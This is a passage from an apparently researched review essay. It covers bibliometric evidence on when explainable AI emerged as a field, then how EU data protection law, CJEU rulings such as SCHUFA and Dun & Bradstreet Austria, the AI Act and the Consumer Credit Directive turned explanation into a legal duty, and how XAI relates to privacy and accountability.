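The count more than tripled in 2018, the largest proportional rise in the series, and Matos and colleagues date the acceleration to that year. But the count rose by only 50 papers in 2018, compared with more than 1,800 in 2025, so the bar for 2018 is barely visible on a chart that runs to 2025.

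Studies disagree about when publications on explainable AI took off, probably partly because their data end in different years. When a quantity roughly doubles every year, the last few years on the chart always look like the take-off. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, whose data end in 2019, saw the change in 2017. Shrinivasa and colleagues had several more years of data and saw very few papers before 2018, a slow rise from 2019 and a steep one after 2020. These are all raw counts, so they also rise when researchers publish more papers about AI in general. The share of AI papers that concern explanation would be a better test.

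Some studies cannot test the date because their authors chose it in advance. *The explainable AI (XAI) in healthcare* (2025) reports exponential growth in publications from 2018 to March 2025, but does not cover earlier years. Shrinivasa and colleagues searched for papers from 2016 onward and started with exactly 3,000 records, a round figure that may reflect a download limit. Earlier studies that they cite had found many more papers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,781 from Scopus, and Celepkolu and colleagues analysed 13,961 from Web of Science.

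### How search terms move the date

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also searched for "interpretable artificial intelligence" and "interpretable machine learning". The first paper was from 2006, and the number grew slowly until 2018, when it reached 33. For "interpretable machine learning" alone, the count rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. With these terms, a literature already existed before 2018 and began growing faster that year, whereas "explainable artificial intelligence" had almost no papers in the preceding decade.

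A stricter search makes the field look younger. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, searched Scopus for English-language journal articles from 2015 to 2025 with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. They found 3,629, the earliest from 2017. This search excludes the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, because their titles, "'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" and "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", contain none of these terms. It would also exclude Craven and Shavlik's paper on TREPAN for the same reason, even if it covered the 1990s.

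A broader search of the same database found 18,254 papers, five times as many, even though it excluded reviews and workshop papers. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "understandable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning".

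The choice of search terms can affect conclusions about what the papers contain as well as how many there are. To find papers that tested explanations on people, Suh and colleagues searched the 18,254 for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback". They read the 253 papers this left and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, reported a study with people. But their phrases did not include "user study" or "participants", which are common ways to describe such work. They acknowledge that the search was imprecise and point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7 percent. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. There is therefore good evidence that most XAI researchers do not test their explanations on people, but the 0.7 percent figure is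 probably too low.

Vocabulary also affects which communities appear to belong to the field. In *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, Alonso and colleagues (2018) found that fuzzy-logic researchers produced about a third of contributions to XAI. Some of these researchers had been organizing events on interpretable rules since 2009. None of the 29 topics in Aria and colleagues' much later collection has a label that mentions fuzzy logic. The fuzzy-logic researchers may have kept publishing at the same rate while the rest of the field outgrew them, or the two searches may have captured different literatures. Either way, their share of the work in the 2018 analysis shows that the field built on earlier research.

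Other researchers hardly appear in the databases. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a neural network, developed largely on blogs and online forums. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for its name together with "machine learning", they found only 23 publications for 2024. They warn that this search misses papers that do not use the term, while a broader one brings in papers on mechanisms in biology and physics.

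### A collection that goes beyond keywords

Jacovi tried to reduce this dependence on vocabulary by defining XAI research broadly, as work on explaining or interpreting AI systems, whether or not its authors used those words. His collection, XAI-Scholar, contains 5,199 papers gathered up to 31 December 2022.

He first searched titles and abstracts for 20 terms, including "interpretability", "feature importance" and "counterfactual explanation". He required at least two matches, because too many papers with only one were irrelevant. This produced 3,101 papers. In a random sample of 100, he judged 99 to be about XAI. He then added 766 papers from reading lists that other researchers had compiled, and picked out 648 more by hand from the 2,000 works that the collected papers cited most often. He found another 709 by following citations and references automatically, using the same two-term rule.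 Finally, he removed 25 that did not belong.

The 99 percent precision applies only to the first step, which supplied about 60 percent of the collection, and it does not measure how many XAI papers the search missed. Jacovi acknowledges that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and authors who use the usual terms, so it is likely to underrepresent the older and less typical work most useful for dating the field.

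Computer science papers make up most of the collection and dominate its overall growth. When Jacovi set them aside, he found that XAI expanded most into other subjects in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Medicine was a clear example, growing rapidly with large jumps in the same three years. This is some support for 2018 as a year when XAI reached new researchers, but 2016 and 2021 were such years too. The 2016 jump came before DARPA's programme started and before the name was common.

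### Did the groups cite one another?

*Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* gives the best picture of the groups just before the growth of 2018. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues presented it in April 2018 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They chose 104 important papers from their own knowledge and found 261 more by searching Scopus for terms that included "intelligible", "transparency" and "black box". They then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 289 that they called core papers, and used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited them.

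They then mapped the core papers, placing two close together if many later papers cited both. The map showed 28 clusters, which they grouped into nine research communities. Work on recommender systems, intelligent agents and context-aware devices (which sense a user's situation and adapt to it) lay close together, so these researchers were evidently drawing on the same literature. Research on interpretable machine learning and on algorithmic fairness was developing mostly separately from this work. The new work on interpretable machine learning also had little connection to the explanation research on expert systems. Research on extracting rules from neural networks was still active but isolated.

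If the test is whether the groups cite each other, XAI was not yet a single field at the start of 2018. The map has some weaknesses, though. Abdul and colleagues drew the boundaries between clusters by eye, although an automatic method gave largely consistent results. They also added core papers when a topic they expected was missing, so the map partly reflects their idea of what the field should contain.

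Later studies suggest that the separation continued. In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) started from Jacovi's collection and added papers that had citation links to more than one paper in it, partly because many early works predate the modern terminology and are not labelled XAI. The resulting network contains 20,604 papers, published between 1889 and 2023, and 306,668 citations.

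Cunningham and Greene looked for groups of papers that often cite one another, and traced how these groups changed from year to year. They identified older research in computer science, statistics and psychology as the field's foundations, and found that recent XAI research made limited use of it. Computer vision researchers, for example, relied more on recent work than on the foundations. Papers on counterfactual explanations and papers in several areas of computer vision also cited one another less than Cunningham and Greene expected, given how similar the papers' subjects and citation patterns were.

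Some applications were especially isolated, including a group of 296 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images, though even this group had citation links to 165 others. A separate review found that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it examined was fit for clinical use. Cunningham and Greene suggest that poor exchange between specialities contributed to such failures, although a citation network cannot show this. Their method of adding papers left out any work with no links to the collection, so the literature as a whole may be less connected than their network.

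Aria and colleagues found divisions in the newest data as well. They grouped 3,488 of their articles by the works they cited and, separately, by their keywords. Two articles that cited the same works were hardly more likely than two random articles to share keywords (the correlation was 0.04). Articles that cited the same works tended to use the same family of models and the same type of explanation. For example, one group cited the main papers on visual explanations of image classifiers and applied these methods to brain tumours and plant diseases. The largest group, with 475 articles, cited surveys and conceptual work and was mostly about explainability itself.

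The exact groups are less reliable than the general pattern. Merging different spellings of the same reference reduced the number of citation groups from 30 to 22 and changed most of their membership. Some separation is also inevitable, because the method sorts articles into groups by differences in what they cite.

There is better evidence that researchers share a small set of reference works. Four of the five most cited works in Shrinivasa and colleagues' data are the LIME paper and the surveys by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada, and Guidotti and colleagues. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024), which covers AI research in general, ranks Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey sixth and Adadi and Berrada's ninth by citations received in 2022. A radiologist and a bank's data scientist may therefore cite the same survey in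 their introductions, but this does not mean they read each other's work.

### What 2018 marks

These records show at most that XAI became visible in 2018. The name began to spread quickly in journals, several surveys introduced newcomers to the subject, and interest grew outside computer science. A search for "explainable AI" would have turned up very little in 2016, but by the end of 2018 it would have turned up a literature with its own introductions. So 2018 is a reasonable starting date if it means when the field gained a public identity.

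The 2018 date fits the other signs of a field less well, since the first workshops and DARPA's funding came earlier. Growth was also already under way before 2018, and most of the papers came long after it, so a single year suggests too sharp a break. "Between 2016 and 2018" describes the field's formation better. If mutual citation is the test, the field has no clear starting date, because the studies of later data still find separate literatures.

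### Privacy and accountability in the records

Bibliometric studies provide less evidence on whether privacy and accountability joined the field. None of Jacovi's 20 search terms contains either word. A paper on whether explanations reveal personal data could enter his collection by matching two other terms, but his analysis would not identify it as a paper about privacy. Someone could search the collection's abstracts for these words, but Jacovi does not report doing so.

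His most relevant result is that 44.4 percent of the citations from computer-science XAI papers to legal papers went to a single work, "Accountable Algorithms". This is weak evidence that accountability was central to what computer scientists took from law, because the percentages in his table would fit a total of only 54 citations, 24 of them to this paper. The subject classification, taken from the Semantic Scholar database, is also unreliable. It places "The Right to Explanation, Explained", a paper about a legal right, under economics. The result is better evidence that computer scientists working on XAI cited little legal research than that they had made accountability part of their field.

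Abdul and colleagues' map is more informative because it includes the relevant literature. It shows accountability and data privacy among the main issues in research on algorithmic fairness. In their topic analysis, Abdul and colleagues grouped this research with interpretable machine learning under the heading "Explainable AI". They described researchers on fairness and accountability as responding to problems in society, and those on interpretable machine learning as mainly wanting to develop methods. Some researchers therefore already placed accountability and privacy within explainable AI by early 2018, but Abdul and colleagues chose the heading themselves rather than deriving it from the citation data.

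Privacy and accountability are marginal in the newer studies. None of the 29 topics that Aria and colleagues found has "privacy" or "accountability" in its label, although one of the largest, with 305 articles, concerns cybersecurity. The labels show only each topic's most characteristic keywords, so articles on privacy could be scattered across several topics. But when Aria and colleagues applied the same method to research on disinformation, they found a topic labelled "algorithmic accountability" with only five articles, so a distinct group of similar size in XAI might also have shown up.

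Matos and colleagues searched specifically for privacy and security but concluded that these themes were peripheral in XAI. Not all of their 8,099 papers are about either subject, because a paper needed only one matching word to be included and nobody checked the results for relevance. Much of the collection concerns medical imaging, and an article about detecting tumours may mention patients' privacy only once.

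## How did data protection law turn explanation into a legal duty?

European lawmakers have connected privacy with explanation since the 1970s, although privacy hardly features in bibliometric studies of XAI. The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagreed for years over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that it does.

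### Why a privacy law requires explanations

Data protection law keeps personal information secret, but it also gives people some control over how organizations use that information, and they cannot exercise this control without knowing what an organization did. Suppose the bank wrongly recorded that the refused applicant had missed a payment. If the bank tells her only that it has refused the loan, she has no reason to look for the mistake. If it sends her a copy of her file, she may find the mistake but cannot tell whether it affected the decision. If she also knows how the formula works, she can see that it did, because without the missed payment she would have scored 0.2 instead of −0.3.

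Custers and Heijne (2022) describe the right of access to one's data as essential for exercising the GDPR's other rights. A person has to know what happened to her data before she can correct or erase it, object to its use or claim compensation.

Data protection law required some explanation of automated decisions before the GDPR. A French law of 1978 gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when an organization relied on the results against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions. Lawmakers carried this right into the GDPR just as neural networks were making it harder to satisfy, rather than inventing it in response to deep learning.

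### Which words bind

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains both articles and recitals. The articles create rights and duties. The recitals, which precede them, give the lawmakers' reasons and help courts to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The provisions most relevant to explanation are these:

| Provision | When it applies | What it gives the person |
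|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | An organization collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences |
| Article 14(2)(g) | An organization gets the data from another source | The same information |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access | The same information |
| Article 22(3) | A contract or the person's consent permits an automated decision | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision |
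| Recital 71 (not binding) | An organization makes an automated decision | The safeguards of Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Of these provisions, only the recital contains the word "explanation". Article 22(3) lists the same safeguards except explanation, although the words "at least" leave room for more.

The binding rights are also limited in scope. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a loan officer instead considers the bank's score with other evidence and makes her own decision, the applicant may have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn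 the logic behind the score.

Article 5 of the GDPR, which sets out its general principles, also requires organizations to process personal data transparently. It makes them responsible for following these principles and for being able to demonstrate that they do, a duty it calls "accountability".

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In a 2016 workshop paper that brought the GDPR to the attention of machine-learning researchers, Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. An applicant could then ask, for example, which of her details most influenced the result.

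Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in December 2016 with a paper whose title denied that the GDPR contains any such right. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. An organization must supply the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. At that point the bank can say only that it scores applicants on income and missed payments.

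Article 15 is harder to interpret in this way, because a person can ask for access after a decision. But it uses the same wording as the other two articles, and Wachter and colleagues argued that the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to future decisions. They also pointed out that lawmakers had considered including a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it out. In their view, the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed about the system.

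Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles responded in 2017 that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable her to exercise her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations could be separated so easily. An applicant who has the bank's formula and her own details can work out her score, so a general explanation of that system also explains her refusal. The argument is weaker for a neural network because no applicant could do the calculation by hand, but the bank could do it for her.

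In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Margot Kaminski agreed that recitals are not binding on their own, but argued that courts and regulators use them to interpret provisions that are. She therefore thought Recital 71 should influence the meaning of Articles 15 and 22. She also treated individual explanations as part of a larger set of duties, such as assessing risks before using a system.

Wachter and colleagues' case was strongest on the wording and drafting history. Selbst and Powles, and Kaminski, relied more on the purpose of the articles, and EU courts consider purpose as well as wording. The dispute was also partly about the meaning of "explanation", since nobody denied that the bank had to provide some information about its logic. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), Prajescu and Confalonieri still called the right to explanation in the GDPR "implicit".

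### Counterfactuals as an answer to the law

Wachter and Mittelstadt still wanted people to receive explanations. In 2017 they and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain decisions "Without Opening the Black Box", a phrase from their paper's title. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change to get a different result in future. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that she would have received the loan with an income of 37.5 thousand. She could then check whether the bank recorded her income correctly, argue that the threshold is unreasonable, or apply again after a pay rise.

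The proposal also avoided two objections companies had made to explaining their systems, because the person doesn't need to understand a neural network and the company reveals little about how its network works. The authors thought counterfactuals could go beyond what the GDPR strictly required while placing relatively little burden on organizations.

They acknowledged that counterfactuals would not be enough where people need to understand how a system works in general or need statistical evidence of discrimination. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates the second problem. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the Dutch tax authorities used a model that was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. A counterfactual could perhaps have shown a family that its nationality mattered, but someone would have had to compare many families to discover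 the difference in rates.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court documents as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong.

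SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Hesse data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court was concerned that OQ would be unable to get an explanation from anyone. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under Article 15(1)(h). The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score was calculated. The same problem would arise if the bank bought its scores from another company instead of calculating them.

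The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. The duties of Article 22 can therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) to produce such scores lawfully. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as "permitted only under certain conditions". According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for the court there to decide whether German law provides such an exception.

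The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But the phrase "draws strongly" leaves national courts to judge how much influence a score must have. The court also did not specify what a company must tell someone who has a right to information about the logic.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a person must learn

That question reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to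 disclose more.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it refused because it considered that the agency had already told CK enough, so she went back to court.

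The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to disclose to CK. This included the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer.

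The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. The information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, but the operator had refused her because of the agency's assessment. The agency had apparently explained a different result from the one used against her.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result in her case. It reasoned mainly from the article's purpose, since people cannot fully use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The court also used Recital 71, which is not binding, to help interpret the binding article, much as Kaminski had suggested. Its focus on what a person needs to contest a decision is close to Selbst and Powles's reading.

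The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. (A controller is the organization that decides why and how to process personal data.) The court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complex to explain.

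The court suggested that it could be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left the Vienna court to judge whether this would be enough for CK. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed eight years earlier. The court also held that if the result used against CK differed from the one the agency reported to her, the agency had to explain the difference.

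The ruling probably also requires more than some national courts had required. Górski reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that an Amsterdam appeal court had required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court had taken a similar view. An applicant who learns that income usually counts more than missed payments still doesn't know which of them led to her refusal. The CJEU requires an explanation of her own result.

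Under the ruling, the bank's original two-input formula, with a short explanation of how the applicant's details affected her score, could well be concise and intelligible enough. For the neural network, the bank would need a counterfactual or some other simplified account, and would have to make sure that it described what the network actually did. A decision tree that only approximates the network, as TREPAN's did, would misdescribe some refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". The CJEU did not discuss such approximations or say how closely an explanation has to match the model.

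### Trade secrets and other people's data

The expert in CK's case proposed disclosing the formula and a list of other people's scores. Disclosing the formula could damage the agency's interest in keeping its model confidential, and the list could reveal those people's personal data. The CJEU prescribed the same procedure for both conflicts.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court. The authority or court weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not withhold the information just by claiming a trade secret, and CK was not automatically entitled to everything on the expert's list.

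Austrian law, as a general rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance. The court also repeated the principle in Recital 63 that protecting trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

This procedure lets someone other than the company examine the model, which may help CK more than receiving the formula herself. But an authority that cannot analyse a neural network may have to rely on the company's account of what is secret and how the network works. Someone who wants to contest the refusal of a €10 phone contract may also be unwilling to spend years in court as CK did.

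### Explanation duties in newer laws

Two newer EU laws cover decisions that may fall outside the GDPR because a person takes part in making them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) requires lenders to explain creditworthiness assessments.

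| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | Decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output and that significantly affect a person | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
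| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer | The lender |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects |

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants, and a manager reads the ranking, interviews several people and makes her own choice. A rejected applicant might have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86, because the AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. The applicant would have to believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer would then have to explain both the decision and the program's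 role in it, which is more than most XAI methods provide.

The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to consumer credit, even though credit scoring is also a high-risk use, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the same reasoning would presumably leave fully automated decisions to the GDPR.

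It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. Under the AI Act as adopted, it was to apply from 2 August 2026. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027, but the Act set that date only for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those duties, so postponing them does not by itself postpone the right to an explanation. But a deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

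The Consumer Credit Directive covers many more loans than the GDPR does. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so the refused applicant would be entitled to an explanation even if a loan officer had considered the score and made her own decision. The consumer can also give her point of view and ask for a review. Because it is a directive, each member state has to write these rules into its own law, and they apply from 20 November 2026. Górski considers the directive's scope much clearer than the GDPR's but the content of the explanation still vague. The "logic" of an assessment could mean anything from the categories of data to the calculations for one applicant. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is an obvious guide because the GDPR's wording is similar, although the CJEU was not interpreting the directive.

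### Can XAI methods meet these duties?

Researchers have begun to compare these legal requirements with what XAI methods can do. In the 2024 paper *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues concluded that different areas of European law require explanations with different properties. They found that current methods did not fully meet these requirements, especially the requirement that an explanation describe the model correctly.

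Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), went further and ranked individual methods. They reviewed 30 surveys of XAI covering more than 100 methods, and kept the methods that at least ten surveys cited. They then scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model), stability (whether similar cases receive similar explanations) and brevity.

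A legal expert worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires of an explanation. For Article 86, it has to concern a single decision, identify all the factors that really influenced the output, be stable and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counts for half as much as stability.

A method's final score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation) and brevity, each on a scale up to 1. SHAP gets 5 out of 5 on both measures of faithfulness, 4 on both measures of robustness and 3 for brevity, which gives it results of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and a final score of 0.80. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that is enough to produce the model's output, comes second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, gets 0.67.

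The order below first place means little. By the same formula, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, also scores 0.67, tying with RuleSHAP, although Sovrano and colleagues leave it out of their top three. DiCE does well on brevity but gets the lowest possible score for stability, because repeated runs can produce different counterfactuals. The bank might then tell one refused applicant to earn more and another with identical details to clear her missed payment. LIME, which scores only 0.40, is as unstable as DiCE, less faithful and easier to manipulate.

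Sovrano and colleagues chose the scores for each property by judgement. They first asked ChatGPT for estimates, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They found that changing the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking. But they did not vary the property scores in the same way, and those are at least as open to dispute. For example, SHAP's full marks for faithfulness assume exact calculation, whereas practical versions usually approximate. The researchers also warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

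The ranking also does not measure whether people understand the explanations or can use them to contest a decision, which was the CJEU's main concern in interpreting the GDPR. The court suggested that an explanation could show how a changed input would alter the result, while the ranking puts SHAP well ahead of DiCE. These positions do not strictly conflict, because they concern different laws. But a list of attributions can be faithful and stable without telling an applicant what to do next. The ranking also leaves out inherently interpretable models, which might satisfy the law without a separate explanation method.

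Górski argues that technical explanations do not meet consumers' needs. Most XAI methods, he says, serve developers who want to find faults in a model, and their outputs confuse everyone else. In his group's earlier research, lawyers who saw explanations from tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret them. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments, but the tools gave them text with the most influential parts highlighted.

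Górski proposes that lenders should instead justify their decisions. A justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the result. He compares this with a court judgment. A judge must give reasons that the parties can challenge, but she does not have to describe what happened in her brain as she decided. If she relies on an expert witness, she cannot just write that the expert decided the case. In the same way, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal only by citing a credit score.

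This would explain some things that an attribution cannot. SHAP may show that a missed payment lowered an applicant's score by 0.4, but not whether the bank was entitled to use a disputed payment or why one late payment should matter for a small loan. The rules that MYCIN displayed also lacked this kind of justification.

But a justification can be persuasive without describing how the model reached its result. The bank's network might refuse an applicant because of her postcode, while an employee writes a lawful justification based on her income. The applicant would then contest reasons that played no part in the decision. The GDPR's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" rules this out for fully automated decisions. A justification would therefore have to use reliable information about the model, and a method such as SHAP or a counterfactual search is one way to get it.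 Górski accepts that technical methods can help the person writing the justification, and objects mainly to giving consumers their raw output.

Prajescu and Confalonieri suggest presenting legal reasons more formally, using computer models of argument. These models can represent a precedent as a rule favouring one side, a rule favouring the other, and a third rule that decides which prevails. In the bank's case, a missed payment might be a reason to refuse the loan and a later agreement to repay the debt a reason to grant it, and the third rule might give the agreement priority. An applicant could then dispute a particular fact or the order of priority. The approach is easiest when the program itself reasons with such rules. For a neural network, someone would still have to show that the arguments match what the network does.

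Górski also thinks a large language model could draft justifications from the details of a case and the output of explanation tools. He warns that such models can present false information as fact, and proposes adding logical rules, written by experts, for the most common cases. His group is still developing the system, so there is no evidence yet on whether its justifications would be accurate or help consumers contest a refusal.

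## In what sense does explainable AI include privacy and accountability?

The GDPR regulates explanation, privacy and accountability together, but that does not make them parts of one research field. Writers on XAI treat privacy and accountability as purposes that explanations serve, as constraints that explanations must respect, or as separate principles alongside explainability within responsible AI. They often don't say which they mean. Each view has some support, but there is much less for the stronger claims that accountability is a dimension of XAI or that privacy depends on XAI. Most official documents list explainability, privacy and accountability separately, although British guidance counts information about data and responsibility as part of an explanation.

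### Purposes, constraints and separate principles

Suppose the bank's network lowers an applicant's score because of her postcode, and nobody at the bank knows this. A feature attribution reveals it, and the bank's data protection officer decides that the bank has no good reason to use her address, so the explanation has served privacy. It also serves accountability if a regulator then uses it to question the bank's managers. To show that XAI serves these purposes in practice, researchers need evidence that explanations help people protect data or hold organizations to account.

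The bank could explain the refusal by showing the applicant the files of three similar customers who failed to repay. She might find this easy to understand, but it would reveal their debts to her, so privacy limits the explanations the bank can give. An attribution depends on the reference applicant, so the bank could also choose one who makes the postcode look unimportant. Accountability gives it less freedom to do so, if it must justify the choice to a regulator.

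Explainability, privacy and accountability are separate principles if an organization can satisfy one while violating another. The bank can encrypt its records and delete old ones without explaining any decision. It can also publish its scoring formula and leave its customers' files on an unprotected server. A court can order the bank to compensate an applicant even if nobody finds out why the network refused her.

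These claims can all be true, but evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, an experiment that recovers personal data from explanations shows that privacy constrains XAI, but not that explaining a model protects privacy or that privacy research belongs to XAI.

### A definition that depends on the audience

The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, one of the most cited works in the field, did much to connect explainable AI with privacy and accountability. It circulated in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2020. Its title ends with "toward Responsible AI".

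The paper starts from DARPA's definition, under which XAI should help people to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. It argues that this leaves out other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking whether a model is fair. It then adapts a dictionary definition, in which an explanation consists of the "details or reasons that someone gives" so that other people can follow something. In the adapted version, a model gives the details or reasons to make its own functioning clear, and explainability always depends on the audience.

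The audience matters even when the model is simple. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that logistic regression, a standard statistical model similar to the bank's formula, is transparent in itself but may need post-hoc visualization for non-experts. The bank's formula could therefore be explainable to a loan officer but not to the applicant.

This definition doesn't mention privacy or accountability, but it can include both. DARPA mainly had in mind the people who operate a system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' audiences also include managers, regulators and the people whom decisions affect, and they identify two needs that most of these audiences share: understanding the model and complying with regulation. A regulator may want an explanation to check whether a bank follows data protection law, so privacy can be part of what an explanation is for.

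### Nine goals, with privacy last

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues then listed nine goals that researchers had given for explaining models, and the works that pursued each one. Many works appear under several goals:

| Goal | What an explanation should help people to do | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to the decision they have to make | 111 |
| Transferability | Judge where the model's limits are and reuse what it has learned | 50 |
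| Accessibility | Take part in improving a model without being technical experts | 31 |
| Confidence | Judge whether the model is stable and reliable | 15 |
| Fairness | Find bias in the model or its data | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | 9 |
| Interactivity | Interact with the model and adjust it | 8 |
| Causality | Find relationships that might be causal | 7 |
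| Privacy awareness | Assess what the model has captured from its data | 1 |

The survey describes privacy awareness as "almost forgotten in the reviewed literature". The one work it cites for privacy awareness is also listed under informativeness and confidence. These numbers show what explanation researchers said they wanted, as classified in the survey. They cannot show how much attention privacy researchers paid to explanation, because the survey collected work on XAI.

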